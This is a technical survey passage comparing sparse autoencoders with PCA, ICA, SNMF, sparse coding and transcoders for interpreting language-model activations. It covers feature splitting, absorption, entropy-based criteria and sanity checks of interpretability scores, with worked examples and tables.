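The SNMF study left out PCA and ICA on the grounds that earlier work had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. Their reputation for being worse than SAEs comes partly from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which scored 150 latents per method in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. GPT-4 described each latent from text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

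SAE latents scored much higher than PCA, ICA, random directions and single dimensions in the early layers, but the gap then narrowed. ICA, the best of the alternatives, was about equal to SAEs in layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran ICA on less data because it converged slowly. They used about 4 million activation vectors for ICA and 5 to 50 million for the SAEs. They didn't include ICA in their causal test. The test used sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving something, and measured how many latents they had to change to make the model give a different name. SAEs needed fewer changes than PCA.

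Later results for PCA are mostly poor. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, PCA ranked below most other methods, including SAEs, for steering and concept detection in a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. PCA can beat SAEs at locating where a model holds some information, but it usually does worse than simple supervised methods.

ICA has done better in newer work. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that earlier studies used software that doesn't suit language-model activations. They tested FastICA, the standard algorithm, on a million activation vectors from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. It met the strict convergence criterion in only two layers. A few tokens with very long activation vectors were part of the problem, so they scaled every vector to length 1 before running the algorithm. They also accepted a result if about 95% of the latents had stabilised. With both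 changes, ICA gave usable results in ten layers, with about a fifth fewer iterations in total.

They then compared ICA with public SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In one test, a linear probe had to recognise a concept from a small number of latents. ICA was competitive with the SAEs and better than PCA. The other test measured whether changing a few latents disrupts the probe for one concept without disrupting the probes for others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the number of changed latents was small or moderate.

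Liu and Han's work with ICA may be the closest thing to a test of per-latent entropy on language models, since ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions, which also have low per-latent entropy. They found that the directions of public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random ones, even though SAEs aren't trained for this, and that ICA's directions are even less Gaussian.

Non-Gaussian activations don't guarantee that a latent has a clear meaning. Cunningham and colleagues found weak correlations, between 0.15 and 0.24, between a latent's interpretability and how skewed or heavy-tailed its activations were. Liu and Han's results come from the residual stream and token embeddings, not MLP neurons. They present ICA as a first look at a layer that takes little compute, and SAEs as the better choice when a researcher needs a large, detailed dictionary.

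### Dead latents in MLP layers

When Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP neurons, many latents never activated on any text, except in the early layers. PCA and ICA avoid this problem. One dictionary had twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, but fewer than half were active enough for the automated scoring. It therefore had fewer usable latents than the layer had neurons, although the extra latents were meant to give it more. The active latents were often more interpretable than neurons.

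An inactive ReLU latent gets no gradient, so training cannot reactivate it once its input is negative for every token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists three common causes of these dead latents: poor starting weights, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and other latents that already account for the common patterns. It puts 10% to 50% of latents in a badly tuned SAE in this category.

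More latents survived in MLP layers when Cunningham and colleagues gave the encoder and decoder separate weights instead of shared ones. Bricken and colleagues, working on an MLP layer, periodically restarted dead latents from inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Raising the penalty gradually at the start of training can also help.

ICA can't produce a dead latent because whitening gives every output a variance of 1. SNMF rescales each latent's strengths so that their squares add up to 1 over the dataset, which also keeps every latent in use. But neither rule makes a latent meaningful, and some of ICA's outputs may be arbitrary axes, which it returns when data is nearly Gaussian.

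### The cost of a one-step encoder

An SAE computes a code with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Sparse coding, the older approach that Olshausen and Field applied to images, has no encoder. It finds the code for each input by holding the dictionary fixed and adjusting the code in many small steps to lower the loss. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies how much accuracy SAEs lose by using an encoder instead.

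The three colours show why it costs anything. If at most two colours are present, every vector (x, y) has exactly one correct code, and the strength of red, when red is present, is

r = x + |y|/√3

r is x + y/√3 for mixtures of red and green, where y is positive, and x − y/√3 for mixtures of red and blue, where y is negative. A ReLU latent has only one set of weights, so it can't compute r correctly for both. If its weights are right for every mixture of red and green, its output for an equal mixture of red and blue is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, even though that mixture contains red. Solving for the code separately for each input would find both colours.

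O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that if there are more latents than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no encoder of this kind recovers every code, even when the correct code is unique. This is because the inputs to the ReLUs all come from a vector with fewer dimensions than the code, so they can't vary freely enough. The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code, so an SAE could still do well on the combinations that are common in real data.

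In synthetic tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, the researchers measured how well the recovered codes correlated with the true ones. When every method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding's codes were more than 10% better than the SAE's, and its dictionary was about 10% better. Half of the true feature strengths were negative. If these SAEs used a ReLU, which can't output negative values, that may explain part of the gap.

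Results on a language model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods, each with 16,896 latents, on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. The methods were an ordinary SAE, sparse coding, and an SAE whose encoder was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 8,448 units. GPT-4o described 500 latents per method, then predicted which new examples would activate each one. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating examples that GPT-4o found.

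| | Ordinary SAE | Neural-network encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median F1 | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The L0 for sparse coding counts only activations above 0.00001, since none were exactly zero.

Sparse coding did not improve on the interpretability of SAE latents, which suggests that inaccurate codes were not the main thing limiting it. However, O'Neill and colleagues think they probably trained the sparse coding poorly. The neural-network encoder had a large advantage, but they don't know why.

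The advantage would be less useful if it arose because a more powerful encoder can compute properties of the input that the language model itself never computes or uses. Even from a latent with a clear description, we could then learn more about the encoder than about GPT-2. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly for this reason. O'Neill and colleagues consider that restriction too cautious, because transformer layers themselves perform complex computations. One could settle this by changing the latents and checking whether the model's output changes as their descriptions predict. The F1 score doesn't test this.

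The 2024 study used only an SAE with an L1 penalty and left TopK and JumpReLU SAEs for future work. Newer results don't show that solving for codes afresh is better in general. Liu and Han tested ITDA, a sparse-coding method that needs little training, and found that it did worse than ICA at recognising concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that speed is the SAE's main advantage and that classical dictionary learning can still find better dictionaries in some cases. Speed matters a great deal for large datasets. Sparse coding on GPT-2 took 100 steps per batch, while the SAE's encoder took one.

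SNMF has no encoder either. Encoding new text would require repeating the update for S with the dictionary fixed. Shafran and colleagues avoided this by measuring how similar the new activation vectors were to each direction.

### Transcoders and Mixture of Decoders

Factorisations and SAEs describe the activation vectors that a layer produces, but not how it produces them. A transcoder imitates the whole MLP layer instead. It reads the layer's input h and predicts its output:

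z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

MLP(h) ≈ W_out z + b_out

A transcoder is trained to minimise the error in its prediction of the layer's output, plus an L1 penalty on its latent activations z. The formulas look like an SAE's, but the input and the target are different vectors, and the neuron activations don't appear in them. Unlike SNMF, a transcoder therefore can't show which neurons work together. However, each latent links a pattern in the layer's input to an effect on the layer's output, which makes it easier to follow a computation through several layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, transcoders perform at least as well as SAEs in published comparisons.

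A substitute layer may reach similar outputs in a different way from the original, and errors build up when substitutes replace many layers. For example, researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The training loss for these transcoders uses a tanh penalty, like the one Anthropic had dropped for SAEs because the latents were hard to interpret.

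*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes another replacement for a dense layer, the Mixture of Decoders, which has many specialised sublayers but activates only a few for each token. Each sublayer applies its own linear transformation to the input, while a transcoder latent can only add more or less of one fixed direction to the output.

### Unequal data, dictionaries and compute

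The comparisons above differ in much more than the method. The table lists the conditions for each.

| Comparison | Activations | Latents | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and ICA (2023) | residual stream | 1,024 and at most 512 | 5 to 50 million vectors and 4 million |
| SNMF and public SAEs | MLP neurons and MLP outputs | 100 and many thousands | 200 sentences and billions of tokens |
| SNMF and small SAEs | MLP neurons | 100 each | 200 sentences each |
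| ICA and public SAEs (2026) | residual stream | at most one per dimension, and many thousands | 1 million vectors and billions of tokens |
| SAE and sparse coding (2024) | residual stream | 16,896 each | 406 million tokens each |

Only two of the five comparisons matched both dictionary size and data, and neither matched compute or L0. One of those two used far too little data for an SAE, and the other didn't cover MLP neurons. None of the five included both SNMF and ICA.

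SAEs take far more compute than matrix factorisations. Each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and Liu and Han report that the whole collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. A factorisation that does equally well with a few hundred sentences is clearly more efficient for studying a few concepts. But we don't know how either method's results would change if it used as much compute as the other.

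Random starting values are another uncontrolled factor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting values often share fewer than half of their latents, so a small difference between two methods may be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Shafran and colleagues got similar average scores from three ways of initialising SNMF, but the three runs may still have found different latents.

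The 200 sentences also make SNMF's task easier than it would be on ordinary text. They illustrate 20 chosen concepts, so 100 latents allow five per concept. Ordinary text involves far more concepts, and a dictionary of 100 would have to merge or omit most of them. Shafran and colleagues say that scaling SNMF to thousands of latents needs more engineering and may need a different optimisation method. With more latents than neurons, SNMF would also need a limit on the code, and an entropy penalty could help impose one.

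## Why do features split, and would an entropy criterion prevent it?

Features split because narrower latents let an SAE reproduce activations more accurately or with fewer active latents. An entropy criterion would discourage some of these splits, but fewer than one might hope, and a criterion based on per-input entropy even encourages splitting. The evidence about entropy comes mostly from small worked examples, since no published test appears to measure splitting in SAEs trained or selected by entropy.

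### From one base64 latent to three

Bricken and colleagues first reported feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs of different sizes on the same MLP layer. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One was active mostly on letters in base64, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more. The splits didn't always form a tree, because latents could merge as well as split from one SAE size to the next.

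*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models the simplest kind of split, in which several latents replace a single latent with direction d and strength z. The new latents all have direction d, and each is active on a different part of the original latent's inputs. The reconstruction stays the same, and each of these inputs still has one active latent of strength z, so L0, L1 and per-input entropy don't change either. Only per-latent entropy rises. An on/off latent that is active on 10% of inputs has an entropy of 0.469 bits, while two that are active on 5% each have a total of 0.573 bits. The increase is about 1 bit for every input on which the original latent was active, because the code now also records which of the two latents is active.

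*C²R* (2026) penalises such redundancy differently, using a training penalty based on the Minkowski inequality. The inequality implies that the lengths of several vectors add up to at least the length of their sum. If a latent has strength 1 on 100 inputs, its column in the code has a length of 10. If it splits into two latents that each cover half of those inputs, their columns each have a length of 7.07, or 14.1 in total.

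In a trained SAE, the new latents usually point in slightly different directions, which lowers the error. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) writes the direction of each narrow feature as v + αr, where v is common to a whole family, such as fruit, and r is specific to one member, such as apples. If one member is present, a latent for v leaves a squared error of α², while a latent for that member leaves none. Both codes use a single latent, so their L0 penalties are equal and the split gives a lower total loss, however small α is.

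With a per-latent entropy penalty, splitting a latent into two equally common ones adds about 1 bit to the penalty each time the feature occurs, so the split lowers the total loss only if the reduction in error outweighs that bit. This is the best argument for an entropy criterion, because it would rule out splits that barely improve the fit.

Sometimes L0 favours the broad latent instead. If k members of the family are present at once, separate latents cost λk, and a single latent for v costs λ plus an error of α²k. Zhang and colleagues show that the single latent is cheaper when λ is above

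α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and three members present, the threshold is 0.375. With only one present, there is no threshold and splitting always wins. Exact cost calculations on synthetic data agreed with the formula in all 30 settings, but this mostly checks the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on similar data switched where the formula predicts, to within one step of k, in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160M, the balance between parent and child directions followed the predicted order across word families. However, steering with parent and child directions had equal effects on the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show which the model uses.

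A split can lower the training loss even when the data has no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example by Makelov and colleagues, who used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty weights up to about 7. An entropy criterion would count against the larger dictionary. If each input used one latent and all latents were equally common, identifying the one used would take about 9 more bits with 1,000 latents than with two.

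### The latent that misses "short"

When a latent splits, the new latents can together cover everything the old one did. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B in which one latent responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They consider this split harmless because both latents are easy to identify.

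Absorption is a different problem, in which a general latent remains but stops firing on some cases that a narrower latent covers. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The usual examples for the S latent would give a reader no reason to expect this gap.

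The researchers checked that the "short" latent had taken over representing the first letter. Setting it to zero on this token made the model much less likely to name the right first letter, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. After they removed the S direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had this effect.

Feature co-occurrence produced absorption in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they were independent. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent pointed along the sum of both directions. The SAE still reconstructed the input perfectly, using one active latent instead of two when both features were present.

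Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models by looking for tokens where a linear probe correctly identified the first letter but the SAE's main latents for that letter did not activate. They counted absorption if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

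The measured rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. The test also stops working in later layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the letter information has already moved to another token. Shi and colleagues add that the rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and that the tests on trained models cover only first letters.

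### Two features or three latents

*Interpretability as Compression* examines when description length would prevent splitting, using two on/off features, A and B. An SAE can reconstruct them perfectly with either two latents, one for each feature, or three latents, one each for A alone, B alone and both together.

The table compares the two versions when A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, first if they are independent and then if they occur together on 8% of inputs. The L1 values are calculated for directions of length 1 at right angles, so the latent for both features has a strength of 1.41.

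| | Two latents, independent | Three latents, independent | Two latents, together on 8% | Three latents, together on 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Average L1 | 0.20 | 0.194 | 0.20 | 0.153 |
| Average per-input entropy | 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Sum of per-latent entropies | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0, L1 and per-input entropy favour splitting whether A and B are independent or usually occur together, so adding per-input entropy to the loss would make this kind of splitting more likely. Per-latent entropy favours the original two latents when A and B are independent, and the split when they usually occur together.

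*Interpretability as Compression* concludes that description length prevents splitting when the correlation between the features is small, but it has to be very small. If A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, the three latents have the shorter description length once the features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of 0.16. If each feature is present on only 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.017 is enough. In both cases, the features occur together about two and a half times as often as they would by chance. Many pairs of features in ordinary text, such as French text and the word "le", must far exceed that ratio.

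The preference for two latents is also slight when the features are independent. It amounts to 1.7% of the total entropy for features at 10% and about 0.1% for features at 1%. A small gain in reconstruction could outweigh it.

### Animals and birds

Absorption involves a specific feature that never occurs without a more general one, which is the strongest possible one-way dependence. *Interpretability as Compression* uses the example of "animal" and "bird". Suppose animals are present in 10% of inputs and birds in 2%, so a fifth of the inputs with animals also have birds. There are at least three ways to encode this.

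| Code | Average L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", each encoded separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Animal other than a bird" and "bird", each encoded separately | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| "Animal", and then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The second code is absorption, since the animal latent does not activate on birds. The third uses the same latents as the first but saves bits by transmitting the bird latent only when there is an animal. It uses an average of 0.469 bits for "animal" plus 0.1 × 0.722, or 0.072 bits, for "bird". This equals the joint entropy of the two features, so no exact code can have a lower average.

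The paper compares only the second and third codes, and notes that the third is always shorter, though in this example it saves less than half a percent. The paper's formula for the third code's L0 adds the chance that an animal is a bird, which would give 0.30 here. This looks like a misprint, because birds are present in only 2% of inputs.

The first code matters more in practice, because an ordinary SAE has no built-in hierarchy that makes "animal" the parent of "bird". If we add up the per-latent entropies, as the paper does when it selects SAEs, the total is 0.610 bits for the correct latents and 0.544 for the absorbed ones. Entropy then favours absorption, just as L0 does. This could reverse only if animals were present on more than half of all inputs. But the total length of the latents' columns, the quantity in the Minkowski example, slightly favours the correct latents, at 14.5 for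 1,000 inputs compared with 15.3 after absorption.

As a training penalty, however, per-latent entropy might make absorption less likely. Building on a proof by Chanin and colleagues, Shi and colleagues describe a gradual path towards absorption in which the general latent weakens on the shared cases while the specific latent's direction takes over its role. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout. With directions of length 1, the L1 for a bird falls from 2 to 1.62 halfway and 1.41 at the end, so an L1 penalty pushes towards absorption along the whole path.

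Per-latent entropy first rises along this path. Halfway through, the animal latent has three possible values (0 for no animal, 0.5 for a bird and 1 for any other animal), and the total entropy is 0.683 bits. An SAE that had already learned the correct latents might therefore keep them, even though absorption would eventually give a lower total. This rise would be a weaker barrier for real latents, whose strengths already vary. Per-input entropy falls steadily as the animal latent weakens, so it creates no such barrier.

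### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy for absorption doesn't use entropy. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside each other, like Russian dolls. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, as well as the full set. Leaving out a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

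loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Suppose the "animal" latent is in the first group and the "bird" latent is only in a later one. If a bird's vector is v + r, where v is the direction for animals and r is the part specific to birds, the first group can reconstruct v but not r, so its squared error is 1. If the animal latent did not activate on birds, the first group would reconstruct neither part and its error would be 2. Absorption would still use one fewer active latent, but it would now increase the first group's reconstruction error.

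Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test. They are compared below with BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch instead of the number for each token. Both types of SAE have an average L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
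|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Automated interpretability scores for single latents were about the same, which makes sense if those scores are mostly based on inputs where a latent fires and not on the ones it misses.

In a small model trained on children's stories, absorption appeared as the dictionary grew. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words and names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but also kept a female-names latent without such gaps.

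Nesting introduces another problem, because the first groups are small dictionaries, which tend to blend correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this hedging. If the first group's animal latent fires equally strongly for every animal, the direction with the lowest error is the average animal, v + 0.2r, since a fifth of animals are birds. The latent then includes a little of "bird" even when the animal is a horse. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel out. In a toy hierarchy with one general and three specific features, adjusting the weights of the nested errors gave an almost perfect SAE. Finding those weights for a language model would be harder because the true features are unknown.

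*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs have fewer cases where a general latent doesn't fire at all, but a strong specific latent still tends to weaken the general one when both are active. This resembles the halfway point in the bird example. The first-letter test would miss this weakening because it counts only latents that don't fire at all. The paper suggests that fixing the problem may require less sparse SAEs.

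*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds in the hierarchy more directly. Its design had less absorption than a standard SAE and fewer redundant latents across languages. But as Shi and colleagues point out about Matryoshka SAEs, imposing a hierarchy during training doesn't show that the network itself uses one. The design would still make the conditional entropy in the animal–bird example easier to calculate, because it specifies which latents are the parents.

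### Blue squares and Einstein

If splitting only revealed more detail, latents in large dictionaries would be finer versions of those in small ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set that can't be broken down further.

To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they inserted latents from a larger one. Some latents lowered the smaller SAE's error, so it must have lacked that information. Others raised the error because they duplicated information it already had. They separated the two groups by how closely each latent's direction matched any direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2 Small, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

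Shi and colleagues note that the similarity measure is continuous, so the boundary between the groups is partly a choice. But random starting values probably don't explain the result. When Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of the same size from different starting values, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

Some latents in the larger SAEs matched several latents in smaller SAEs, which suggested that they were combinations. To break them down, the researchers trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the directions of a first, which had 49,152. The second SAE used about four of its latents for each direction. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73%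 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

These parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The method also uses only the SAE's weights, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain such combinations. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, with two active for each object. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active. L0 therefore favours a latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

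If all nine combinations are equally common, the six colour and shape latents have a total per-latent entropy of 5.51 bits, while the nine combination latents have only 4.53, even though colour and shape are independent. The six have the higher total because the colours exclude each other, and so do the shapes. Once we know that an object is blue, red and green are ruled out, so encoding the three colours separately wastes bits. Encoding the colour as one choice out of three, and the shape likewise, takes only 3.17 bits in total, the lowest possible. As with animals and birds, entropy favours the simpler features only if the code takes account of how the latents depend on each other.

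### Errors or finer structure

Bricken and colleagues found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. *Interpretability as Compression* cites these as undesirable splitting, which uses up the dictionary without explaining more. But Bricken and colleagues thought it was stranger that their smaller SAE had a single P latent. If only the token P mattered, the network could learn which tokens tend to follow it without using the MLP layer. The narrower latents have different effects on the output, which would explain why the layer represents them separately.

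"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that a layer has an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary returns one latent per cluster. Splitting would then reveal finer detail, and a small dictionary would be a useful summary. As evidence, the paper describes a base64 latent that fires on digits and makes a digit less likely as the next token. This fits the tokenizer, which would normally merge two digits in a row into one token. A latent for "the" in mathematical text also split into versions that predict different nouns, such as "dataset" in machine learning and "quotient" in abstract algebra.

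This evidence is stronger than a plausible description, because the SAE's training objective didn't include the model's next-token predictions. But the evidence covers only a few examples from a one-layer model. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found an opposite case in GPT-2 Small. The model represents which of two positions a name has in a sentence, but an SAE spread this over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning. Shi and colleagues know of no study showing that these latents have separate roles in the model.

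Some splits therefore seem to reflect distinctions that the network makes, and others come from the training objective. Nobody knows how common each kind is. Merging narrow latents into broader ones, as SNMF can do, doesn't show which kind a split is, because a factorisation can merge latents whether or not the network groups them. A better test would be to change each new latent separately. If changing the letter and digit latents for base64 affects the model's predictions in different ways, and changing a single latent for both can't reproduce this, the split reflects a distinction that the network uses.

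Absorption is easier to judge than splitting, because someone who relies on a latent to detect every case of a feature will miss some, whatever the network's true features are. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. This is reasonable for splitting but not enough to solve absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found at every size and sparsity they tested.

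## Can a sparse, low-entropy feature still mix meanings or mean nothing?

A latent can be sparse and have low entropy even if it responds to two unrelated concepts or reflects nothing the network learned in training. The usual interpretability scores don't reliably reveal either problem.

### Two concepts in one latent

Splitting a latent adds a bit to the per-latent entropy penalty, which discourages needless splits. But merging two latents removes the same bit, even if they stand for unrelated concepts.

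Penalizing per-latent entropy can favour a latent that mixes meanings. Suppose French cooking and tax law are each the topic of 1% of inputs and never occur together. If each topic has its own latent, the per-latent entropies add up to 0.162 bits. A single latent that fires on both topics has an entropy of only 0.141 bits, because it doesn't record which topic is present, though a person reading the code would want to know that. Average L0 is 0.02 and per-input entropy is zero in both cases, so neither measure distinguishes them.

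Only the reconstruction error penalizes the merger. A merged latent has one direction for both topics, and the best direction is halfway between the two topics' own directions. If each topic has a strength of 1 and the cosine similarity of their directions is c, the squared error is (1 − c)/2 whenever one of them occurs. The table gives the average error over all inputs, including the error from dropping a topic instead of merging.

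| | Entropy in bits | Error at c = 0 | Error at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 0.162 | 0 | 0 |
| One merged latent | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| A latent for cookery only | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| No latent | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If the directions are at right angles, merging is never best, because dropping tax law gives the same error and saves four times as many bits as merging. At a cosine of c = 0.8, merging causes so little error that the merged latent has the lowest total loss when the weight on entropy is between about 0.10 and 0.127. For topics this rare, merging can give the lowest loss only if the cosine is above 0.75. Unrelated concepts may seldom have directions that similar, but a network will sometimes give similar directions to concepts that a person considers unrelated.

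A feature can have low entropy and mean nothing. If we set the threshold on a random direction so high that the direction fires on one input in 1,000, its entropy is 0.011 bits, far below that of either topic's latent.

### SAEs on random networks

If interpretability scores measure what a network has learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each model and of four altered versions:

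- all the weights replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the learned input and output vectors for each token left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token appears

Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given new text with some tokens marked, and used each description to classify whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. Scores on this task were near chance for the control. In the largest model, scores for the other three altered versions overlapped with those for the trained model. In small models, the trained and altered versions' scores differed more. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

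A random network can score well because it still carries information about which token it received. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". These latents are easy to describe even though they don't reflect anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and randomised models with another measure, token entropy, which is how evenly a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. It is zero for a latent that fires only on the token "papers". Token entropy rose in the later layers of trained models and was generally lower in the randomised models, which had learned nothing. Some latents in the trained model had both high token entropy and high interpretability scores, as we would expect of abstract features. A penalty that rewarded low token entropy might therefore favour single-token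 latents over abstract ones.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has recovered learned features. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. They began with synthetic data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and L0.

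When all 3,200 directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of them, counting any match with a cosine above 0.8 as a recovery. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A code can therefore have the right sparsity and a fairly good fit while most of its directions are wrong.

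Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first had a fixed random decoder, and the second had a fixed random encoder. The third had a trainable decoder, but each of its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. All the SAEs had 73,728 latents. The rows below use different SAE types and sparsity levels, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

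| | Ordinary SAE | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy using the best single latent | 0.70 | not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The second row shows how well one latent detects a concept such as positive sentiment; guessing would score 0.50. With so many latents, some will match a concept by luck. The third row shows whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

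On automated interpretability, the version that stayed near its random start scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. This version isn't very random, because the cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. The strictly random versions explained far less variance and did worse at causal editing, and with a random encoder only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The tests therefore detect some of what training adds, but SAEs that have learned much less still score surprisingly high.

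### Latents for reasoning

A latent can also have a clear meaning that differs from its label. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by finding latents more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Such solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that responds only to one of those words would pass the same test.

In January 2026, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argued that sparsity makes this confusion more likely. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

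h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g is random variation spread over k − 1 other directions and represents the many ways of writing the same reasoning. The dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each of the k directions, all at right angles to each other.

As in the earlier shrinkage example, an L1 penalty lowers every activation by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the reduction is 0.25. The cue's latent falls to 0.75, which keeps 56% of the cue's squared length. If the variation covers four directions, a typical activation is 0.5, and the code keeps about 42% of the variation's squared length on average. If it covers 100 directions, a typical activation is 0.1, and the code keeps about 0.24%. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a fixed λ, the part of the variation that remains shrinks exponentially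 as the number of directions grows. They prove a similar result for TopK.

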